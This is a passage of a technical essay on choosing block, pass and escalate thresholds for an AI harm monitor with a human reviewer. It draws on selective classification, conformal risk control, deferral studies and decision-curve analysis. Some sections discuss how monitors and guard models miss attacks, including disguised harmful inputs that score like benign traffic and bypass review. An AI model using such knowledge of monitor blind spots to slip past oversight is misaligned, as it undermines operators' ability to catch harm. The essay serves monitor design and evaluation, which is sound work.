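Chow's rule is thus the cost-based rule for an operator who considers both errors equally bad and has a reviewer who never makes mistakes. It also needs accurate probabilities. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* (2000) showed that the rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the probabilities are wrong, and proposed a separate threshold for each class. A monitor's two thresholds therefore need not be symmetric around a probability of 0.5.

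### Coverage and selective risk

Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, argued that meaningful costs are often hard to state, and gave the example of an autopilot that hands control back to the driver. They instead described a selective classifier by two measures:

coverage = items the model decides / all items

selective risk = wrong decisions / items the model decides

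Raising the confidence a model needs to make a decision lowers its coverage and usually its selective risk. The *risk–coverage curve* plots one against the other, and a smaller area under it is better. *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) distinguishes two ways to choose a point on the curve. The user can set a maximum risk and look for the highest coverage, or set a minimum coverage and look for the lowest risk. An operator whose staff can review only 500 items a day has to set a minimum coverage.

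Here are four points on the curve for the running example, each from Chow's rule with a different cost of abstaining.

| Cost of abstaining | Items escalated | Coverage | Selective risk | Harmful items passed without review, of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 100% | 0.086% | 79 |
| 0.05 | 293 | 99.7% | 0.043% | 43 |
| 0.01 | 1,233 | 98.8% | 0.024% | 23 |
| 0.001 | 6,767 | 93.2% | 0.007% | 7 |

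### Why overall error misleads when harm is rare

With an abstention cost of 0.05, the monitor decides 99.7% of items and is wrong about only one in 2,300 of them, but it passes 43% of the harmful items. These misses barely raise the selective risk because nearly all the decisions concern benign items. A monitor that passed everything would have a selective risk of 0.1%.

The reviewer in the running example would release another 11 harmful items. This would bring the daily cost to about 54,000, compared with 25,000 for the cost-based cut-offs and 34,900 for the best single cut-off.

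Lowering t, the penalty for abstaining, reduces the misses but also makes the monitor block too rarely, because no single value of t can make it both quick to block and slow to pass. At t = 0.001, the monitor blocks an item only if it is more than 99.9% likely to be harmful, which happens about once every ten days. The reviewer has to judge practically everything else that scores above 1.5.

Overall accuracy has the same weakness on real data. In *Measuring and Improving Model-Moderator Collaboration using Uncertainty Estimation*, Kivlichan, Lin and colleagues (2021) trained models to detect toxic comments on Wikipedia discussion pages and tested them on comments from about 50 news sites. The area under the ROC curve of their basic model fell from 0.97 to 0.78, yet its accuracy rose from 92% to 96%. Only 2.5% of the news comments were toxic, compared with 9.6% on Wikipedia, so a model could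 be right more often even if it was much worse at finding toxic comments.

### Cut-offs with a guaranteed error rate

A cut-off that keeps errors below 1% on a labelled sample may do worse on new items, partly because the operator chose it for doing well on that sample. Geifman and El-Yaniv's *selection with guaranteed risk* allows for this. The user chooses a target error rate and a small probability, δ, of exceeding it. The procedure is as follows:

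1. Sort the labelled items by the model's confidence.
2. Try a cut-off and count the errors among the items above it.
3. Calculate the highest true error rate that is still plausible given that count.
4. If this limit is below the target, try a lower cut-off, which lets the model decide more items. Otherwise, try a higher one. Halve the remaining range each time.

The third step uses the binomial distribution to calculate an upper limit on the error rate. If the model decides 1,000 labelled items and gets 5 wrong, the observed error rate is 0.5%, but the upper limit with 95% confidence is about 1.05%. Each extra attempt increases the chance of getting a low error count by luck, so the procedure divides δ among the attempts. A sample of 5,000 items needs 13 attempts.

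In 2017, Geifman and El-Yaniv tried this on a model that sorted small photographs into ten categories and was right 93.5% of the time. Using about 5,000 labelled images and a δ of 0.001, they guaranteed an error rate below 1%. The model classified 79% of the test images, with an error rate of 0.92% on those images.

Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, showed how much the allowance for chance matters. They used language models to judge which of two texts people would prefer. Each model estimated how likely people were to agree with its verdict, and passed the case to a stronger model if that estimate was too low. If the strongest model's estimate was also too low, the system abstained. The researchers set the cut-offs on 500 labelled cases, starting with the strictest and relaxing it step by step until the upper limit on disagreement reached the target.

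In an experiment on text summaries, the target was 90% agreement with people, with an accepted 10% chance of falling short. The experiment was repeated with 1,000 random splits of the data.

| How the cut-off was set | Coverage | Runs that reached 90% agreement |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 alone, trusting its stated confidence | 90% | 42% |
| GPT-4 alone, using the observed error rate | 58% | 48% |
| Three judges, using the upper limit | 56% | 91% |

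An operator who picks the cut-off that looks good enough on a sample will therefore miss the target about half the time. The guarantee reduced coverage only slightly here, but people would still have had to judge 44% of the cases. On a set of chatbot replies with a target of 80% agreement, they would have had to judge 22%. The models used as judges are now several generations old, so the coverage figures are a poor guide to current models, but the statistical point about choosing cut-offs applies to any model.

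A guarantee on a monitor's overall error is either trivial to meet or takes a very large labelled sample to establish. In the running example, a monitor that passes everything meets an overall error target of 0.1%. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one decision in 10,000 is wrong, an operator would need about 30,000 labelled decisions with no errors.

### Separate guarantees for harmful and benign items

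An operator who cares about missed harm can limit it directly. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, gave a method for any bounded loss that never rises as the cut-off becomes more cautious. The share of harmful items that pass is such a loss, since lowering the lower cut-off can only reduce it. With n labelled harmful items, the operator chooses the highest lower cut-off that satisfies

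(harmful items below the cut-off + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ tolerated share

The extra 1 treats the next harmful item, which nobody has seen yet, as if the monitor will miss it.

Suppose the operator of the running example has 100 labelled harmful items and is willing to pass at most 10% of harmful items. Up to nine of the labelled items may score below the cut-off, because (9 + 1)/101 is 9.9%. The cut-off will typically be about 1.71, which happens to match the cost-based one. Stricter limits need more labels: even if no labelled item scores below the cut-off, a limit of 10% requires at least 9 harmful items, a limit of 1% requires 99, and a limit of 0.1% requires 999.

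This guarantee holds only on average over many samples. Angelopoulos and colleagues tested it on images of growths in the gut, with a limit of 10% on the share of each growth that the model missed. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the average share missed was 9.9%, with a standard deviation of 1.1 percentage points, so many individual splits exceeded the limit. The variation is greater with only 100 harmful items. In the running example, 45% of samples would produce a cut-off that actually passes more than 10% of harmful items.

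If the operator wants 95% confidence in the specific cut-off they will use, at most four of the 100 labelled items may score below it. The cut-off then falls to about 1.35, and the number of benign items above it roughly doubles, from about 4,360 to 8,840 a day.

The same calculation on benign items, which are plentiful, gives the upper cut-off. Together, the two calculations amount to Greiner's two-graph ROC with an allowance for sample size. Like that method, they don't depend on prevalence, whereas the selective risk would rise about tenfold if harm became ten times as common.

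*Conformal triage*, a 2024 method, instead guarantees the two predictive values, making it a counterpart of Coste and Pouchot's grey zone. Its developers tested it at Massachusetts General Hospital with a model that checks head scans for bleeding and other serious abnormalities. They required 90% of the scans labelled high-risk to be abnormal and 95% of those labelled low-risk to be normal. The method left 14% of scans undecided and produced 8 false positives, compared with 233 for a single cut-off with the same accuracy on low-risk scans. Some of the reduction came from moving doubtful scans into the undecided group.

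### What the guarantees assume

All these methods assume that the labelled items and the future ones are *exchangeable*, roughly meaning that they come from the same mixture and their order carries no information. An attacker who finds a new way to disguise attacks breaks this assumption immediately. Jung and colleagues tested a milder change by setting the cut-offs on replies from one group of chatbots and checking them on replies from another. Their guarantee still held in more than 90% of runs, but none of those chatbots was trying to fool the judges.

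The labels also have to be right. The developers of conformal triage took most of their labels from routine radiology reports. On another 827 scans, which a senior specialist had labelled carefully, the low-risk group fell short of its target. The developers think the routine reports had missed some abnormalities. Similarly, if the staff who label a monitor's calibration items overlook a type of attack, the monitor's guarantee does not cover it.

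The method of Angelopoulos and colleagues requires a loss that never rises as the cut-off becomes more cautious, and it can fail completely without one. The total daily cost can rise, because a more cautious monitor misses less harm but blocks and escalates more benign items. Two papers from 2026 extend the method to such losses. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) instead requires only that changing a single labelled item barely affects the chosen cut-off.

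*Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (Aldirawi, Li and Guo, 2026) shows that when an operator picks from m cut-offs using n labelled items, the true loss can exceed its target by an amount on the order of √(log(m)/n), as a share of the largest possible loss. For 100 cut-offs and 10,000 items, this is about 2%. That would be acceptable if losses were all of similar size, but in the running example a single miss has a loss of 1,000 and the average loss per item is 0.25. The 2% allowance would be 20 units per item, so the guarantee would be worthless.

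Like the grey zone's targets, these guarantees don't cover what happens after escalation. *READY or Not* (2026), which proposes a way to approve AI agents for business use, points out that a deferral rate alone cannot show whether a system is acceptable, because it leaves out the results of the deferred cases. At the cut-offs of 1.71 and 2.75, the monitor passes 10 harmful items and the reviewer releases another 6. A guarantee that the monitor passes at most 10% of harmful items would be true, but the whole system lets through 16%.

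### Learning to defer

A model may be unsure about cases that the reviewer also finds hard, and escalating those achieves little. *Learning to defer* instead hands an item to the reviewer when the reviewer is more likely than the model to be right about it. Ideally, developers would train the model and the deferral rule together. But *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (2026) recounts that Mozannar and colleagues proved in 2023 that finding the best combination is NP-hard, even for linear models. No known method can therefore find it efficiently in every case.

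Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2022) avoided this in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis* by leaving the diagnostic model unchanged. Their system, CoDoC, needs only the model's score, the clinician's verdict and the true diagnosis for each past case. From these it estimates how often clinicians are right at each score, separately for patients with and without the disease. It then defers to clinicians at the scores where their verdicts give a better balance of sensitivity and specificity than the model's.

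CoDoC's developers found it unreliable to choose the two cut-offs by searching for the pair that gave the best results on past cases, because such data include few patients with the disease and many pairs do equally well on them. CoDoC instead smooths the estimates across neighbouring scores, which usually leaves one clear region for deferral. A monitor's operator also has few harmful cases and could smooth the estimates in the same way.

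The main test used mammograms from 25,856 women in the British screening programme, 414 of whom had breast cancer. Two radiologists normally read each mammogram, and a third may settle disagreements.

| Who decides | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| AI model alone | 64.9% | 93.9% |
| Normal double reading | 67.6% | 96.1% |
| CoDoC, deferring to double reading | 68.3% | 96.9% |
| CoDoC, deferring to one radiologist | 64.4% | 96.5% |

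Deferring to double reading cut the radiologists' workload by 66%. The version with one radiologist needed 0.15 readings per woman but found fewer cancers than normal double reading. In a separate American test, CoDoC matched the radiologists' sensitivity of 96.7% and raised specificity from 84.5% to 90.9%, but that test included only about 30 cancers.

Deferral doesn't always help. Dvijotham and colleagues also tried CoDoC with five commercial systems for detecting tuberculosis in chest X-rays. It reduced false positives for three, but for the other two, no rule based on the model's score could have brought a significant improvement. Their scores evidently did not separate the cases where clinicians did better from those where the model did better.

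All these tests reused verdicts that clinicians had already given on ordinary caseloads. A radiologist who saw only the cases a model abstained on might perform differently, and so might a reviewer who saw only escalated prompts.

CoDoC also doesn't account for the cost of a review. In the running example, setting that cost to zero would widen the review zone to between 0.06% and 4.5% and raise the number of reviews from about 4,090 to 8,700 a day. The reviewer is only slightly better than the monitor on the additional items, so an operator should escalate an item only when the reviewer's advantage exceeds the cost of a review.

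### How much work abstaining models leave for reviewers

Kivlichan and colleagues studied moderators who can read only a fixed share of comments, from 0.1% to 20%, while a model decides the rest. They compared sending moderators the comments with the highest toxicity scores to sending them those with scores closest to 50%.

They measured *review efficiency*, the share of reviewed comments that the model would otherwise have got wrong. Choosing comments by uncertainty raised it by more than 30 percentage points and also gave the better system overall, though the area under the ROC curve rose by only about 0.01. When moderators could read a large share of the comments, choosing by toxicity became more efficient. This happened at a smaller share on the news sites, where toxic comments were rarer.

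The moderators in this study were simulated and always right, which favours sending them the most difficult cases. Suppose staff in the running example review the 4,090 most uncertain items each day. Uncertainty peaks at a score of 3.8, but few items score that high, so staff would review nearly everything above about 1.75. The cost-based cut-offs need the same number of reviews but block items above 2.75 without review.

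| Rule, with about 4,090 reviews a day | Daily cost with a perfect reviewer | Daily cost with the usual reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Most uncertain items | 14,700 | 34,500 |
| Cut-offs at 1.71 and 2.75 | 16,900 | 25,000 |

The rule that performs better with a perfect reviewer performs much worse than the other rule when the reviewer releases a fifth of harmful items. An evaluation that assumes perfect reviewers can therefore lead to escalating the wrong items.

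More recent studies show how large the review workload can become. *RobustDefect-LLM* (2026), which classifies surface defects in factory products, sent every image with a confidence below 90% to a person. The developers chose this cut-off by trial during development. It sent 237 of the 270 test images to people, who would have caught the model's two errors. The model classified the other 33 correctly, but with so few images, its true accuracy above the cut-off could be as low as 89%. A single cut-off at 60% would have sent only 14 images for review and still caught both errors, but nobody could have known that before seeing the results.

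Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, scored 125 actions by coding agents, most of them chosen to be difficult. Passing an action that should have been blocked counted as 50 times as bad as a false alarm. The best cut-off under this weighting escalated almost everything, and a stronger model could safely pass only a few more actions. Turan, who labelled the actions alone, considered two-thirds of them risky enough to need approval or blocking, so the result is a poor guide to ordinary traffic. It does show that an operator cannot expect cut-offs to save much work when most cases are difficult.

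In *CorrectGuard*, Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman (2026) addressed guard models that return only a label, not a score. They trained or prompted a second model to predict whether each of the guard's decisions was correct. They tested it on 13 public datasets of attacks and ordinary requests, each time leaving one out of the training data to imitate unfamiliar traffic.

The three guard models missed between 46% and 59% of the items they should have flagged. By keeping only the decisions that looked most reliable, Faulkner and colleagues could retain between 37.5% and 52% of decisions at an error rate of 15%. The remaining 48% to 62.5% would need another decision. They designed the method for services whose staff may not read users' data, so that decision would have to come from a model or the user. The 15% is an observed rate and is not guaranteed to hold on new traffic.

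These figures come from test sets in which harm is far more common than in most live traffic, so a monitor with well-separated scores would escalate a much smaller share of ordinary requests. But nothing in the studies suggests that operators who use a newer model can skip measuring the workload on their own traffic.

### Abstaining can widen gaps between groups

A model that abstains when it is unsure usually becomes more accurate on average, but some groups may benefit much less than others. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues tested this on five image and text datasets in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020). On each dataset, earlier models had learned a misleading shortcut, such as guessing hair colour partly from a person's gender.

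Average accuracy rose on all five tasks as the models abstained more. On a task about whether one sentence follows from another, letting the model abstain on half the cases raised accuracy from 65% to 75% for the group it did worst on. Accuracy for the next-worst group rose from 77% to 95%, so the gap between the two grew from 12 points to 20. On the hair-colour task, accuracy for the worst group fell. On the other three tasks, including one on toxic comments, it rose at some levels of abstention and fell at others.

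The cause is confident errors, which remain after a model abstains on the cases it is unsure about. One dataset contained chest X-rays of patients who might have fluid around a lung. Doctors often treat this with a tube, and the model had learned to look for tubes and other devices. It was therefore confidently wrong about patients with fluid but no tube, who are the most likely to be undiagnosed.

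A monitor may treat disguised attacks in the same way. Suppose that 10 of the 100 harmful items in the running example look so ordinary that their scores follow the same distribution as those of benign items. Only 4% of them would score above the lower cut-off of 1.71, so the reviewer would rarely see one. Lowering the cut-off to catch half of these attacks would mean escalating half of all benign traffic. The operator would have to find such attacks some other way and retrain the monitor on them.

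Jones and colleagues found that abstention helped every group after they trained the model to be about equally accurate on all of them. This training requires knowing which group each example belongs to. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) warns that an institution could also use a model's uncertainty as an excuse to turn away people it would rather not serve. An operator that holds users' requests until they are reviewed should therefore compare escalation rates and waiting times across groups, as well as errors.

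### How these methods compare with the medical ones

| Method | What the operator fixes | What the method promises | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chow's rule | Cost of abstaining, relative to an error | Lowest average cost, if the probabilities are right | Unequal errors, reviewer's mistakes |
| Selection with guaranteed risk | Error rate among decided items | Target holds with a chosen confidence | Difference between misses and false blocks, reviewer |
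| Conformal risk control, harmful items only | Share of harmful items passed | Limit holds on average | False blocks, review costs, reviewer |
| CoDoC | Weight of sensitivity against specificity | Best balance, if the estimates are right | Review costs |
| Two-graph ROC | Sensitivity and specificity | Targets hold on the sample | Prevalence, all costs, reviewer |
| Grey zone | Harmful share of blocked and passed items | Targets hold on the sample, at the assumed prevalence | All costs, reviewer |
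| Uncertain interval | Accuracy inside the zone | Limit holds on the sample | Prevalence, all costs, reviewer |
| Cost-based thresholds | All costs and the reviewer's accuracy | Lowest average cost, if the inputs are right | Sampling error |

The machine-learning guarantees are strongest in allowing for small samples, which is the medical methods' main weakness. But they don't determine which error rate an operator should aim for. A guarantee that a monitor passes at most 10% of harm is equally valid whether the loss from a miss is 100 or 100,000.

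An operator can therefore derive the cut-offs from costs and use the statistical methods to test them. Suppose 10 of 100 newly labelled harmful items score below the lower cut-off of 1.71. The operator can then be 95% confident that the monitor passes no more than about 16% of harmful items. The operator set the cut-off without using those 100 items, so the calculation needs no correction for having searched for a cut-off that did well on them. If 16% is too much, the operator can label more items to make the estimate more precise, or lower the cut-off and send more items to review.

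## Comparing rules by net benefit: decision-curve analysis

The harm a rule does each day depends on how bad a miss is compared with a false block, and people who agree about a monitor's accuracy may disagree about this comparison. In *Decision curve analysis*, Vickers and Elkin (2006) proposed a way to compare diagnostic models across a range of views on this, using only the data researchers already use to test the models.

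### Net benefit

The method scores each rule by its *net benefit*:

net benefit = true positives / n − (false positives / n) × p / (1 − p)

Here n is the number of items and p is the threshold probability. The weight p/(1 − p), the odds at the threshold, equals F/M, the loss from a false block divided by the loss from a miss. This ratio is 0.01 in the running example, so 100 false blocks cancel the benefit of catching one harmful item. Millard's *Evaluating classification performance across operating contexts* traces the formula to an 1884 article by C. S. Peirce on measuring the success of predictions.

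*Net benefit approaches to the evaluation of prediction models* (2016) compares the weight to an exchange rate. A doctor who would biopsy at most ten patients to find one cancer accepts up to nine unnecessary biopsies per cancer found, which implies a threshold of 10%.

Net benefit is measured in true positives, so a net benefit of 0.07 is equivalent to finding seven cases per 100 patients with no false alarms. When harm is rare, net benefit is easier to read per 100,000 items. The running example has 100 harmful items per 100,000, so a perfect monitor would score 100, and each score is also a percentage of the maximum.

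### Reading one curve

A decision curve plots net benefit against the threshold probability. It also shows the net benefit of intervening for everyone and for no one, since a model that can't beat both isn't worth using.

*A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) uses an invented study of men with a raised level of prostate-specific antigen, a blood protein. One in ten of the men has a high-grade cancer. Doctors can biopsy all of them, none of them, those who are positive on a test with 40% sensitivity and 90% specificity, or those whose risk is high enough according to a statistical model.

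The reader picks a threshold on the horizontal axis and looks for the highest line above it. At a threshold of 10%, each unnecessary biopsy cancels a ninth of the benefit of finding one cancer. Biopsying 100 men finds 10 cancers, but the 90 unnecessary biopsies cancel that benefit, so the net benefit is zero, the same as for biopsying no one. The lines for biopsying everyone and biopsying no one always cross where the threshold equals the prevalence. The test finds 4 cancers and leads to 9 unnecessary biopsies, for a net benefit of 3 per 100 men. The model's net benefit is about 4.4. Compared with biopsying everyone, that is equivalent to avoiding about 40 unnecessary biopsies per 100 men without missing any cancers.

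At a threshold of 5%, biopsying everyone has a net benefit of 5.3, compared with 3.5 for the test. A man who tests negative still has a 6.9% chance of cancer, so a doctor with a 5% threshold should biopsy him. The model has a higher net benefit than biopsying everyone at thresholds above 2% or 3%. Vickers and colleagues stop the curve at 20% because they think nobody could reasonably demand a higher risk before accepting a biopsy. The model has the highest net benefit across almost the whole range, so doctors can adopt it without agreeing on a threshold.

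Here are five points on the curve for the monitor in the running example, using one cut-off and no reviewer. The cut-off changes with the threshold.

| False blocks as bad as one miss | Threshold probability | Block nothing | Block everything | Monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 0 | 90 | 97 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0 | 0.1 | 87 |
| 100 | 1% | 0 | −899 | 65 |
| 10 | 9% | 0 | −9,890 | 37 |
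| 1 | 50% | 0 | −99,800 | 14 |

The monitor has a higher net benefit than blocking everything or blocking nothing in every row. But if a miss were as bad as 10,000 false blocks, the monitor's net benefit would be only 7 higher than that of blocking everything, which would shut the service down. At ratios well below 1,000, blocking everything makes no sense, so the relevant comparison is with blocking nothing.

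### Adding the reviewer

The standard formula covers two actions, block and pass. For a rule that also escalates items, the formula must add a benefit for the harmful items the reviewer catches and subtract penalties for the reviewer's false blocks and for the reviews themselves.

net benefit = [H − (F/M) × B − (r/M) × R] / n

H and B are the numbers of harmful and benign items blocked by the monitor or the reviewer, and R is the number of reviews. With the cost-based cut-offs of 1.71 and 2.75, the monitor blocks about 60 harmful items and the reviewer about 24 more, for an unrounded total of 84.1. Subtracting 5.0 for the 503 false blocks and 4.1 for the 4,093 reviews gives a net benefit of 75.0.

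In the running example, net benefit per 100,000 items always equals 100 minus one-thousandth of the daily cost, so the two measures rank rules identically for any one set of costs. Net benefit has the advantages of a unit that people can picture and a natural zero, which is the result of blocking nothing.

The charge for reviews corresponds to what medical researchers call *test harm*. Vickers and colleagues explain that investigators ask how many patients they would test to find one case if the test were perfect, then subtract the reciprocal of that number from the net benefit. An operator willing to run 1,000 perfect reviews to catch one harmful item has a test harm of 0.001, which is r/M in the running example. Only escalated items incur this harm, so the operator multiplies it by the share of items escalated.

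If nobody can agree on the cost of a test, researchers can calculate the *test trade-off*, the number of tests that doctors must be willing to perform for each additional true positive. *A simplified MyProstateScore2.0 for high-grade prostate cancer* compared tests based on 18 genes with simpler ones based on 7. The larger test was worthwhile only for someone willing to run at least 122 or 229 tests, depending on the version, per additional true positive. The researchers concluded that it was not worth collecting the data for. The figure of 229 could range from 126 to 1,369 depending on how they cleaned the data, because the trade-off is calculated by dividing by a small difference in net benefit.

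In the running example, the cost-based pair has a net benefit of 79.1 before subtracting the cost of reviews, compared with 65.1 for the best single cut-off. The 4,093 reviews therefore add the equivalent of catching 14 more harmful items, or one for every 294 reviews. An operator can judge whether that is worthwhile without assigning a cost to either a review or a miss. At these cut-offs, the reviews would be worthwhile if each cost no more than about 3.4 units. Above that, the operator would need a narrower zone.

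Medical researchers have also drawn decision curves in which the action is escalation. *A reproducible open-data framework for interpretable breast cancer diagnosis and cytopathology education* evaluates a model that sends suspicious cell samples to an expert or for a tissue test. The thresholds range from 5%, where a missed cancer is 19 times as bad as an unnecessary escalation, to 30%, where it is 2.3 times as bad. Over most of this range, the model had a higher net benefit than escalating everything or nothing. But the standard formula counts every escalated cancer as found. Counting every escalated harmful item as caught would be a mistake in the running example, because the reviewer releases one in five of them.

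### The rules compared

The next table applies the three-action formula to every rule from the earlier sections, with the original costs and reviewer. Chow's rule uses an abstention cost of 0.05, and two-graph ROC uses targets of 95%.

| Rule | Harmful items blocked | Charge for false blocks | Charge for reviews | Net benefit per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost-based pair | 84.1 | 5.0 | 4.1 | 75.0 |
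| Grey zone | 74.6 | 2.3 | 4.6 | 67.7 |
| Arbitrary pair, 1.5 and 4 | 77.8 | 3.4 | 6.7 | 67.7 |
| Best single cut-off | 76.8 | 11.7 | 0 | 65.1 |
| Chow's rule | 46.4 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 46.0 |
| Two-graph ROC | 94.2 | 51.8 | 3.8 | 38.6 |
| Uncertain interval | 94.2 | 52.8 | 3.5 | 37.9 |

The cost-based pair of cut-offs necessarily ranks first, because it minimises the same costs that the table uses to score it. The size of the gaps between rules is more informative than the ranking. Two-graph ROC and the uncertain interval stop the most harm, but false blocks offset more than half of that gain. An operator with one well-chosen cut-off and no reviewer would do much better than one using either of these methods.

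The grey zone does no better than the arbitrary pair of cut-offs. Both leave more than three-quarters of the harmful items to an imperfect reviewer.

Some of these scores depend more on the chosen settings than on the method. For example, an abstention cost of about 0.002 would raise the score for Chow's rule to 65.5, the same as for the single cut-off, but the operator would need to know the costs of both kinds of error to find that setting.

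### Changing the cost ratio

The order of the rules could depend on the assumption that a miss is as bad as 100 false blocks. This table varies that ratio and keeps a review one-tenth as bad as a false block. The cut-offs for the first and third rules change with the ratio, while the others stay fixed.

| False blocks as bad as one miss | 10 | 50 | 100 | 200 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost-based pair, recalculated | 50 | 68 | 75 | 81 | 91 |
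| Cut-offs kept at 1.71 and 2.75 | −7 | 66 | 75 | 80 | 83 |
| Best single cut-off, recalculated | 37 | 57 | 65 | 73 | 87 |
| Grey zone | 6 | 61 | 68 | 71 | 74 |
| Chow's rule | 42 | 46 | 46 | 46 | 46 |
| Two-graph ROC | −462 | −17 | 39 | 66 | 89 |

The same rule ranks first at every ratio, but the order of the others changes. The grey zone has a higher net benefit than the single cut-off at ratios of 50 and 100 but a lower one at 200. Two-graph ROC is far worse than blocking nothing at a ratio of 10 but ranks second at 1,000, where its many false blocks hardly matter. Chow's rule shows the opposite pattern and ranks second at 10.

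An operator who is sure only that the ratio lies between 50 and 200 can still choose the cut-offs of 1.71 and 2.75. Throughout that range, they beat every rule in the table except the recalculated pair, and they never fall more than about 2 points behind it. If the ratio could plausibly be anywhere from 10 to 1,000, no fixed pair in the table would be safe, and the people responsible would have to narrow the range first.

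### Why a curve cannot supply the cost ratio

The fact that the monitor's curve is highest at the lowest thresholds does not mean that a low threshold is best. Kerr, Brown and colleagues (2016) explain why in *Assessing the Clinical Impact of Risk Prediction Models With Decision Curves*. Researchers can draw a decision curve from predicted risks and outcomes alone, and these data contain no information about the harm of a missed case or an unnecessary treatment. In the running example, net benefit rises from 65 to 97 as the ratio goes from 100 to 10,000 only because the calculation gives false blocks almost no weight.

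Investigators should first settle on a reasonable range of thresholds and then check which model does best within it. Some researchers instead pick the range where a model most outperforms the alternatives and advise treating patients whose risk falls in that range. Vickers and colleagues call the use of a decision curve to choose a threshold a "frequent and fundamental misunderstanding".

An operator may still use net benefit to choose cut-offs on the monitor's score. Once people have fixed the cost ratio, the operator can try different pairs of cut-offs and keep the one with the highest net benefit. It is a mistake to let the cost ratio vary during this search. The cost-based formulas do the same thing algebraically.

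A single curve can also mislead when groups have different thresholds. Kerr and colleagues simulated two models with nearly identical curves for a whole population. For a subgroup with a threshold of 40%, the population curve put the second model's net benefit at 0.196, but the true value in that subgroup was 0.143. For another subgroup with a threshold of 60%, the curve showed 0.134, but the true value was 0.191. Each model was the better choice for one of the subgroups. An operator that weighs errors differently for spam and weapons requests should therefore draw a separate curve for each category, using only that category's traffic and harms.

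### Miscalibrated scores

Analysts normally calculate a decision curve by assuming that people act on a model's probabilities without adjusting them, so miscalibration lowers the curve. Vickers and colleagues imagine dividing every predicted cancer risk by ten. The area under the ROC curve would not change, but a man with a 40% risk would hear that it was 4% and would probably refuse a biopsy.

If the operator of the running example calibrated the monitor on a test set in which half the examples are harmful, then applied the 1% threshold without correcting the scores for prevalence, the monitor would block more than half of all traffic and its net benefit would fall from 65 to −414. Net benefit would fall only to 62 if the monitor overstated the odds of harm by a factor of two, and to 27 if it overstated them by a factor of ten.

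Kerr and colleagues argue that it is inconsistent to derive a threshold from the harms of wrong decisions and then apply it to probabilities known to be wrong. They accept that a miscalibrated model's decision curve still shows the net benefit of using the model as it is. An operator who buys a monitor and can't recalibrate it needs this information.

Millard, Sperrin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models*, suggest drawing a second line that shows the model's net benefit at each cost ratio with the best possible cut-off. The gap between the lines is the net benefit that recalibration alone could add. In the case above it would be 479 points, so the operator should correct the scores before considering replacing the monitor.

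### Whether curves need confidence intervals

Net benefit calculated from a sample is uncertain, and statisticians disagree about how to treat that uncertainty. *Extensions to decision curve analysis, a novel method for evaluating diagnostic tests* (Vickers, Cronin and colleagues, 2008) added confidence intervals to the method, among other things, and the software that Kerr and colleagues released draws them on every plot. By 2019, Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg were arguing that these intervals matter little to a decision. For example, if someone hurrying home can take either of two buses, and past journeys averaged 30 minutes on one route and 35 on the other, they should take the faster one even if the difference isn't statistically significant.

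Suppose the operator in the running example compares the cost-based pair with the best single cut-off on a sample with 25 harmful items and plenty of benign ones. If the pair beats the single cut-off by its true margin of 10 points, the 95% confidence interval for that margin is about −5 to 24. An operator who required statistical significance would keep the single cut-off, even though the pair has about a 90% probability of being the better choice. With 100 harmful items, the interval would be about 3 to 17.

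The bus argument is convincing when the operator must use one rule or the other and can switch cheaply. Even then, the interval helps the operator decide whether to label more items, a use that Vickers and colleagues accept. The argument is weaker when a change is expensive to reverse, such as one that requires hiring reviewers.

### Brier scores and cost curves

Machine-learning researchers have other ways to judge probabilities and costs together. The *Brier score* is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0. In *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025) restate the old result that the Brier score equals a model's average loss over all threshold probabilities from 0 to 1, weighted equally.

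Assel and colleagues objected in 2017 that no doctor would use many of those thresholds. The objection is even stronger for monitors. Half the weight falls on thresholds above 50%, where a false block is worse than a miss, and only 1% falls on thresholds below 1%. A monitor that gave every item a 0.1% probability of harm would have a Brier score of 0.001, where 0 is perfect, although it could not tell any two items apart.

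Flores and colleagues respond by averaging the loss over a limited range of thresholds, such as 5% to 20%. The operator of an AI monitor could use 0.5% to 2%. They also show that net benefit at a given threshold equals the prevalence minus a multiple of the loss, so net benefit and loss rank models in the same order at that threshold.

Millard and colleagues reach the same conclusion about *cost curves*, which plot a model's loss against the relative cost of the two errors. The methods differ when results are averaged over thresholds. Net benefit fixes the value of a true positive and changes the cost of a false positive as the threshold moves, whereas the Brier version holds the sum of the two error costs constant. Either assumption can be wrong for a particular use, so the weights in the average should come from the actual decisions.

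Researchers still average net benefit. *Integrating Clinical Priorities into the Technical Validation of Machine Learning Classifiers*, for example, sums it over thresholds from 5% to 50%. In the running example, that would mean adding columns with different units. Each point of net benefit is worth 1,000 units of cost at a ratio of 100, but 10,000 at a ratio of 1,000, where a miss counts ten times as much.

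### Why standard accuracy measures cannot rank the rules

Every rule in the comparison uses the same monitor, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.98 and a sensitivity of 75% at a false-positive rate of 1%. These figures therefore cannot explain why one rule scores 75 and another 38. They do not account for the prevalence, the harm from each kind of error, or the reviewer.

They can also lead you to choose the wrong monitor. Suppose a second monitor gives a quarter of harmful items the same scores as benign ones, but gives the rest an average score of 4.5 instead of 3.

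| | Original monitor | Second monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Area under the ROC curve | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| Sensitivity at a 1% false-positive rate | 75% | 74% |
| Net benefit, one miss as bad as 100 false blocks | 65 | 69 |
| Net benefit, one miss as bad as 1,000 false blocks | 87 | 73 |

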